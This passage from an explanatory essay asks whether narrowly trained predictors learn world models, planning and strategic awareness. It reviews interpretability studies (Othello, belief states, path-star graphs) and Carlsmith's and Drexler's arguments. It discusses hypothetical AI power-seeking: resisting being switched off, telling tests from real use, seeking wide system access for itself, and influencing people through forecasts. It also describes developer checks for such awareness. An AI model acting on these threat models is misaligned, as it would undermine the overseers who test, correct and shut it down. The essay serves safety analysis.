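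This could explain two findings that seemed to conflict. Probes can recover almost the whole board because pre-caching and circuit sharing support features even for discs that don't affect the next move. But when Vafa and colleagues trained networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Direct learning doesn't train a network to distinguish such boards, so the network represents their differences less robustly.

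The evidence for the second half of this explanation is indirect, since Rofin and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning tests. They also trained only one Othello network and measured influence only for 16 central squares at every fourth move, and the results varied a lot between positions. Their network was smaller than the original Othello-GPT. Linear probes on the original are more than 99% accurate, so any gap between the two groups of discs must be small in that network.

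The classification of discs is also imperfect. When two lines each make a move legal, a disc on one of them may count as useless even though the network uses it. But such errors would make the two groups look more alike, so they can't explain the difference between them.

Blocking pre-caching in Othello did much more damage than its small influence in the table might suggest. Training became less stable, the network never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and probes recovered the board much less accurately. The broad definition of the shared component probably explains part of this discrepancy.

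### Training that ignores later tokens

The method for blocking pre-caching, called myopic training, comes from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). Attention heads can still read the activations at earlier positions, but an error in a later prediction no longer changes how the network computes those activations.

If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, the ordinary gradient is the sum of ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with j ≥ i. Myopic training keeps only the terms with j = i. A myopic network can still benefit from earlier positions if the features that help there also happen to help later. Wu and colleagues call this possibility the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The myopia gap, which is the increase in loss under myopic training, measures how much a network gains from pre-caching.

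They built a task in which pre-caching should matter a great deal. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The value of sin(10xₙ) never helps with the output at position n, because the sum covers only earlier numbers. But if the network computes the value there, later positions don't have to compute ten sines at once. Ordinary two-layer networks did this and had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. Myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines even when p was 0.01 and each sine had only about a 10% chance of being needed for any later output.

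Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary text. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. For a network of this size, most of the useful information at earlier positions seems to be breadcrumbs.

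Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with size in Pythia language models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, they started from models that had already had ordinary training, so their results don't show what large myopic models would learn from scratch.

Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in tiny networks trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. The two studies used different data, network sizes and amounts of training, so it is hard to say why the gaps differ so much. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well with and without pre-caching. In the middle layers, pre-caching had more influence than direct learning on only one tested feature, a word's position in the story.

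Researchers can decode later tokens from a language model's activations, but this is weak evidence of pre-caching, because features that serve the next token may carry the same information. To test whether pre-caching explains the decoding, Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time in the language model Gemma 2 and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. The features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than the others to a linear readout of tokens up to five places ahead.

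### Keeping track of hidden states

These experiments trace one feature at a time. The theory of optimal prediction describes everything an ideal predictor has to distinguish. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this theory to predict what they would find inside trained networks.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of three outputs: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, according to which output comes next. Someone who starts reading in the middle of the sequence doesn't know the state, but can keep a probability for each one. These probabilities make up a belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, then after token x the new belief is

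η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

At the start, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 1 (probability 1/6). The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the belief is now 2/3 that a random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second token is 0, it is equally likely to be the random bit or the fixed 0, so the belief becomes 1/2 that the fixed 0 comes next and 1/2 that the fixed 1 does.

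| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after.

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two other sources. The first has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the final residual stream to the probabilities of the three states reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point at the centre.

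The second source produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that the next token doesn't require. These distinctions could be recovered only from the activations of all layers together, and the final layer had lost many of them. This is expected, because the final layer's output is used only to produce the next-token probabilities.

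Shai and colleagues argue that a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will predict worse later. A theorem backs this argument for networks that carry a running summary forward, but for transformers, which can reread earlier tokens, it is a hypothesis that the experiments support. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore finds solutions with a linear geometry that the task does not require. They did not edit the activations to test whether the network uses the beliefs.

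The theory offers an explanation for why game-playing networks represent the board. In a random Othello game, the moves so far determine the board, so the ideal belief has no uncertainty about the board and must distinguish any two boards that allow different continuations. In human chess games, the belief must also include facts such as the players' strength. The residual stream has far too few dimensions to hold a separate probability for every possible board, so a network must compress its beliefs. The theory doesn't yet predict what the network will leave out.

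### When training misses a structure the next token needs

Next-token training can also fail to teach a network what it needs to predict a token correctly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple route-finding task in which this happens.

The graph has a start node in the centre with several separate arms leading away from it, and the goal is at the end of one arm. Suppose one arm runs S, a, b, G and another runs S, c, d, e. The text lists the connections in random order, names the start S and the goal G, and then gives the route S, a, b, G. Only the first step requires a choice between arms. An easy way to choose is to work backwards from G to b and from b to a, which is next to S.

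In training, however, the network sees the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts a later one. Given a, it can predict b by following the one connection that leads outwards from a, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned this shortcut, the later nodes no longer help it learn to find a route. Only the first step still provides a signal for that, without any of the intermediate steps that would make the method easier to learn. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls the first step an "indecipherable token".

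Transformers and Mamba networks both failed on new graphs of the same kind. A network that has learned only to follow connections has to guess which arm to take, so with two arms it would be right half the time. A network must find the route to reach the lowest possible loss, so the training objective favours the right solution, but training doesn't reach it.

This result is compatible with pre-caching. Training on later tokens leads a network to prepare a feature in advance only if the feature makes those tokens easier to predict. In the graph task, each later node follows from a single connection, so a plan would no longer help once the network has the first step. In Othello, the colours of the discs continue to matter for predicting later moves, and they are harder to work out from the earlier moves.

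The maze-solving transformers described earlier read similar lists of connections and found the right path in more than 90% of mazes, possibly because mazes have forks at many distances from the target. A network can learn the easy choices near the target first and build on them, whereas the star-shaped graphs have a single fork at the start. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

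Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct answer during training, so that the network had to predict the whole route from the graph alone. This prevented the shortcut, and in some settings the networks then learned the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently, but treats the results as further evidence that showing the network the correct earlier nodes causes the problem.

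### Predicting several tokens at once

A less drastic change leaves the earlier tokens visible but trains the network to predict several future tokens from each position. Some features, such as the walker's exact position in the earlier five-position example, then have a direct use that they lack in next-token training. Shai and colleagues point out that perfect prediction requires the same belief states whether the network predicts one token or several, so the benefit of training on several must come from what networks learn in practice.

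In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues compared next-token training with two-token training on routes through graphs of 100 nodes. They took pairs of records that had different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead, and measured how similar the network's activations were within each pair. After next-token training, the similarity was only 0.03 higher than for random pairs on a random graph, and no higher on a street-like one. After two-token training, it was 0.21 higher on both graphs.

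Training on more distant tokens can also blur the rules for the next step. Suppose the data contain two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a small linear model that Zhong and colleagues trained to predict two steps ahead began to favour the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. In full networks on the random graph, training on four tokens lowered the total probability of legal next steps from 99.5% to 98.5%.

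They also used a test based on taxi routes in Manhattan, which Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2024. Training on four tokens instead of one raised the accuracy of a linear probe for the taxi's current location from 92.6% to 96.4%. With occasional forced random detours, the same change raised the share of routes that still reached the destination legally only from 69.2% to 70.8%. But the networks became worse at identifying which continuations were legal from one situation but not from another.

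Zhong and colleagues reduced some of these problems by training the network's forecasts to match its later activations on the real route. With this addition and a horizon of eight tokens, 73.3% of routes remained valid despite the detours, but a network with a correct map of the streets would score 100%. Training on several tokens therefore seems to make some of the missing structure easier to learn without producing a reliable map.

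### Which facts the extra features cover

The extra features in these experiments all help to predict some other token in the same kind of sequence. This is expected because each component of the gradient comes from the loss on tokens in the training data. Pre-caching and circuit sharing can lead a network to learn facts that matter elsewhere in an Othello record, but they don't push it to learn facts that no Othello record depends on.

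A network may still learn some facts as by-products. Pre-caching would not lead a network to represent the colour of a disc that has no empty squares left on its lines. Circuit sharing might preserve the colour anyway, because the same weights computed it a few moves earlier, when it still mattered. Rofin and colleagues grouped such discs with discs that become relevant again later, so their results don't show whether networks represent both. Probing the two groups separately would be a simple way to find out. The score in random games is a more extreme case, since none of the three routes would lead a network to track it.

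## Whether narrow training leads to broad planning and strategic awareness

Knowledge of anything but Othello would not help a network predict random Othello games. In other narrow domains, people and companies produce the training data, so a network trained on it might learn about them. This matters for the AI safety proposal to keep AI systems narrow so that they never acquire the knowledge and planning ability needed to seek power.

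The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines this proposal in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His report is about AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and carries them out.
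- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent accurately enough what gaining or keeping power over people and the world would bring about. Such a system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a human could.

A system can plan without strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an agentic planner, but its models are limited to the Go board. A system can also have broad models without planning on its own behalf. An excellent business plan that a language model writes on request doesn't count as agentic planning unless the model writes it to promote its own objectives.

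Carlsmith points out that many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance. Specialised systems may therefore have less need for either. He thinks systems that have both but are skilled at only one kind of work would be less dangerous than general ones. A system that is very good at hacking or designing viruses could still do great harm, though, so narrow skill is a weaker safeguard than a lack of planning or strategic awareness.

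He also gives a reason to doubt that narrow tasks will keep out these properties, which "could in principle arise in unexpected ways" or be hard to prevent. For example, training a sufficiently sophisticated system to predict text might lead it to plan internally using broad models of the world, and its designers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts from information that seems harmless to people.

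Carlsmith gives this possibility less weight. His main reason for expecting developers to build systems that plan with strategic awareness is that such systems would be useful. His example is also far from narrow, since text covers almost everything people write about. The claim that narrow data could have the same effect needs a separate argument.

### An argument from the game results

The experiments with games suggest such an argument:

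1. A network that predicts the records of a narrow domain well models the process that produces them.
2. In many useful domains, this process includes people and institutions, and sometimes the AI system itself.
3. A network that predicts such records well enough will therefore model those people and institutions, and perhaps itself.
4. The network will use these models to plan.

If every step were correct, developers couldn't rely on narrow training to prevent strategic awareness.

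The best evidence for the first step is that when experimenters edit a network's internal representation of the board, its moves change to match. Chess networks also infer how strong the players are. The best objection is that these models are incomplete. An opponent that looked for illegal moves found some in every chess network tested, and a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly couldn't easily learn to predict forces. So a network can predict familiar data well and still have a poor model of the process that produced it.

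One reply is that a system that has to succeed at many different tasks has less room for such gaps. This reply has a mathematical version for systems that pursue goals.

### What agents with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. For each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state is fixed. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The paper uses the stronger definition of a world model from reinforcement learning, which here means an approximation of all these probabilities.

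The agent receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. An experimenter can then use its choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

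|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 51 gives an estimate that is off by at most 0.105. At depth 5,001, the maximum error is about a tenth of that.

The proof uses bets, which can be illustrated with a lamp whose switch works only some of the time. The experimenter asks the agent to press the switch 100 times, each time with the lamp off, and to make the lamp come on either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If a perfect agent bets on "more than 29" when k is 29, but on "at most 30" when k is 30, the switch must work about 30% of the time. The agent can't choose well for every k unless its choices reflect this probability, even if nobody designed it to estimate probabilities.

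Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If the lamp is off, pressing the switch may turn it on, but waiting never will. An agent that wants the lamp on at the next moment should press the switch whether it works 10% or 90% of the time, so its choice doesn't show how likely the switch is to work. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that the choices of an optimal agent with only immediate goals place no useful limit on what the probabilities could be.

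Next-token prediction differs from immediate goals of this kind because a predictor has to output the probability itself. If a network gives the lamp a 10% chance of coming on when the true chance is 90%, its loss goes up. The result about immediate goals is therefore no evidence that next-token predictors lack world models. The main theorem doesn't apply to them either, because a network like Othello-GPT receives no goals. The theorem supports the first step of the argument only for systems that act, and only if they can achieve many different goals within their domain.

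### Extensions and limits of the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state, if their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to prove the theorem for agents that don't choose at random. The original proof used goals that combine a very large number of sequences.

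In the extension to hidden states, an agent must know the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. In the proof, moving at random is the best strategy after the first action, and the agent shows its knowledge only in which bet it accepts. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. Many narrow AI systems are closer to this case, because developers score them on records rather than on the facts those records describe.

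Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on failures at every goal with a minimum average performance. Suppose an agent has to choose between a plan that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. If it achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, it can choose the worse plan at most 15% of the time. Good average performance therefore limits how often an agent can confuse situations that call for different plans. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

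The theorems don't show that narrow competence brings broad knowledge, mainly because the model they guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent achieves its goals. An agent that could bring about any position on an Othello board would have to know how discs flip, but not who owns the computer it runs on.

The model may not even cover all of that environment. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents able to carry out a limited set of intentions must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of the relevant actions in the relevant situations. A robot that picks up blocks has to predict what happens when it closes its hand next to a block, but it may not need to predict the results of every other movement equally well. In the paper's simulated table-top tasks, planning with partial models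 earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.0001, the formula above allows an error of about 0.002 at depth 51, about twenty times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions of the theorem. Being switched off might be such an event if it seldom happens during training.

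### When people produce the records

The second and third steps of the argument depend on what produces the training data. Four cases show how much this can vary:

| Training records | What produces the next item | Hidden facts that could help to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Random Othello games | The rules and chance | The board |
| Human chess games | The rules and two players | The position and the players' strength |
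| Protein sequences | Evolution and the physics of proteins | The protein's shape, its function and the kind of organism |
| Market or workplace records | Many people, organisations and programs | Beliefs, incentives, authority and the behaviour of other AI systems |

A protein sequence is a string of letters that stand for amino acids. Evolution tends to keep sequences that produce working proteins, so a network could predict missing letters better if it represented the protein's shape or function. Researchers also influence the data, because they have sequenced some organisms far more often than others. A network could benefit from representing how common each family of sequences is in the database, but this gives it no reason to model the researchers. A network could learn very little from such data about the effects of gaining power over people.

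Workplace records are very different from records of games and mazes. A company might train a network on its messages, purchases and requests for approval. To predict whether a manager will approve a request, it helps to know who has authority over whom, how much money is left in the budget and which colleagues the manager trusts. If the company uses an AI assistant, the records may also include the assistant's messages and the times an administrator suspended its account. Although the task is still narrow, these facts are a local version of what strategic awareness requires.

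The experiments described so far support only part of this account. The strength of chess players is a property of people, but it is a single quantity. The agents that Kobayashi and colleagues studied were simulated, as were the planets in the orbit experiments. None of the networks were trained on real protein, market or workplace data, so the experiments don't show what networks trained on such data represent about people.

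The best objection to the third step is that coarse summaries may be enough. A network that predicts share prices could benefit from tracking how unstable prices have recently been, which reflects the behaviour of thousands of people, without modelling any of those people or their beliefs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the general point that what a world model keeps depends on the task.

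The reply is that finer distinctions can improve predictions. Suppose a share price falls sharply. The price may soon recover if a fund had to sell its shares to repay a loan, but it may not if the sellers had learned bad news about the company. These cases differ in the sellers' reasons, and a network that can use the pattern of sales to distinguish them will predict later prices better. But the gain may be small, or the records may not contain enough information to distinguish the cases. A network could also learn that two patterns of sales have different consequences without representing anyone's reasons.

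Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, give a precise condition under which an agent has to represent a hidden fact. For example, a delivery robot might work in two buildings that have identical junctions. It has to turn left at the junction in one building and right in the other, but nobody tells it which building it is in. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the junction must differ between them.

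Suppose that a wrong turn costs at least 10 units of reward, that the robot always passes the junction, and that it falls at most 1 unit short of the best possible result in either building. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the contents of its memory must then differ between the buildings by at least

1 − 1/10 − 1/10 = 0.8

on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If the same turn were right in both buildings, the robot would not have to remember which one it was in.

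The same condition applies to facts about people, including whether developers are testing a system or customers are using it. If a system's goals call for different actions in these two situations, it can't do well in both without distinguishing them. Yamin and colleagues give no reason to expect its memory to distinguish them if the goals call for the same actions in both. Whether a system needs to track facts about people therefore depends on whether those facts change what it should do, not on how narrow its task sounds.

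### Predicting people and knowing what would influence them

Even a detailed model of people may not give a system strategic awareness. That requires knowing what would happen if the system acted, whereas a predictor learns what usually follows in the records it was trained on.

Suppose the company's records show that managers rarely refuse requests from accounts with wide access to its computers. This could be because wide access makes approval easier, or because the company gives wide access to people it already trusts. Both explanations can lead to the same predictions, so a network could predict the records well without distinguishing between them. But they differ on what would happen if an AI system obtained wide access for itself.

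The theorems concern how states change when an agent chooses an action, not just which actions and states tend to occur together. Agents are better placed to learn this because they can act and see what happens. Richens and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

A network that only predicts may sometimes get similar evidence from its records. If the company once gave everyone wide access on the same day, the records would show whether approvals then became more common. Networks trained on periods with many such changes therefore have more opportunity to learn causes than networks trained on a stable period, but no comparable theorem in these papers guarantees that they will.

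### From a model to a plan

The fourth step requires a system to use its world model as well as have one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that an agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The chess network Leela sometimes represents a winning line but chooses another move, so a network can contain useful information without acting on it. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness also requires the system to use its models to make plans.

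The best support for the fourth step is that planning helps with so many tasks. Carlsmith expects such by-products to be more likely the more useful planning is. He suggests that even a system that only makes predictions might benefit from planning which data to attend to and which lines of reasoning to pursue. These plans concern the system's own computation and could improve its predictions without any attempt to influence people.

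Turning a good world model into a planner may also take little extra work. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined objective in its environment, without further data. Kobayashi and colleagues added small controllers to their networks, which suggests that people might easily turn a predictor into an agent, but not that a predictor becomes one by itself.

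The best objection is that training on fixed records doesn't reward a network for influencing people. Its outputs don't change the next item in the record, so it can't lower its loss by changing what people do. Predicting someone who plans may require representing that person's plan, but the plan serves the person's objectives.

This objection is much weaker when training no longer uses fixed records. If a trading firm let its price predictor place orders and rewarded it for profits, the system could do better by choosing orders for their effect on other traders. Selection could also favour influential forecasts without an explicit reward. If many clients act on a forecast, their trades may move the price towards it, so a firm that keeps its most accurate forecasting systems may end up with those whose forecasts are self-fulfilling. Those systems would not necessarily plan their influence.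 In both examples, the pressure towards influence comes from how the firm uses the system, not from narrow prediction alone.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objects that studies of highly capable AI have usually treated it as the mind of a rational agent that pursues its own goals. He proposes thinking of AI systems as services instead. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he described a service as something a system does for someone with bounded time and resources.

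Drexler's main argument starts from AI research and development, which consists of many tasks, most of them relatively narrow and technical. AI can automate these tasks one after another, so progress could speed up greatly without a single self-improving agent. The resulting collection of AI services could eventually cover every human task, including developing new services. Agents would still exist, but as one class of product rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress", as EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him.

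Drexler's position allows AI systems to model people well. The abstract of his Future of Humanity Institute report describes services that draw on strong models of what humans approve and disapprove of. A service that drafts a contract might therefore have a detailed model of the people who will sign it, but its task would still end with the contract, and it would have no reason to acquire money or computers for later use. Drexler could accept that narrow predictors come to model people and still deny that they will plan to gain power.

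Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model of AI development fitted reality quite well, although language models were very unlike anything he had expected. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. But language models matter to anyone who relies on narrowness, because they learn from a very broad range of text before developers give them bounded tasks.

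Carlsmith agrees that specialised systems have advantages. He also thinks that much of Drexler's case targets self-improving agents and agents with unbounded aims, which are not the focus of his own argument that planning is useful. His main concern about services is that people will combine them. He imagines a company that automates the work of its chief executive. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems has to pursue earnings itself, but the combined system does so through planning and strategic awareness.

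A modular design gives people places to intervene. In Carlsmith's example, humans could judge the plans themselves instead of relying on a system that predicts their judgement. However, he expects pressure to remove the humans as they come to slow the rest of the process. General systems can also be more convenient, since one assistant that handles email, travel and scheduling is easier to work with than three that the user has to coordinate.

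### What a developer relying on narrowness would have to check

A developer would first need to know whether a system was trained narrowly or is only used narrowly. Carlsmith notes that developers trained GPT-3 generally on text and later fine-tuned it for specific tasks such as coding. Likewise, a system that answers only questions about proteins may retain everything it learned from the internet if it started as a general language model.

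If the training really was narrow, the developer should look at what produced the records as well as their subject. Protein sequences alone contain little about people, but laboratory notebooks about the same proteins might show who controls the equipment, who approves experiments and when someone shut down an automated system. For each such fact, the developer can ask whether it would help predict any part of the records or affect which action earns a reward.

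The developer could then train probes for these facts and compare their accuracy with what simpler cues would allow, as Garg did for Othello. Editing the activations would show whether the system uses the information. A failed probe wouldn't prove the information is absent, since some maze networks solved their mazes even though linear probes couldn't recover the layout.

If a system accepts goals, the developer can also test it without access to its activations, by offering it bets like those in the proof by Richens and colleagues. The bets would be about events the system isn't supposed to have information about, such as how often an operator responds to an alarm. Good bets would suggest that the system has this information. Bad bets would be uninformative, because a system that has the information may still plan poorly or may never have encountered this kind of goal.

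Planning needs a separate test, because a system can pass or fail these checks without planning. In Sokoban, experimenters edited a network's internal representation of its route and watched whether its next steps changed. A developer could similarly edit a system's representations of later outcomes, including whether people will leave it running, and check whether its present action changes to suit the edited outcomes.

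The developer would have to repeat the checks whenever the system's training or its connections to other software change. A network that predicts protein sequences may not need a model of people. But if a laboratory connects it to a language model that chooses experiments and a program that orders supplies, the developer has to test all three together, including what they do when someone refuses an order.
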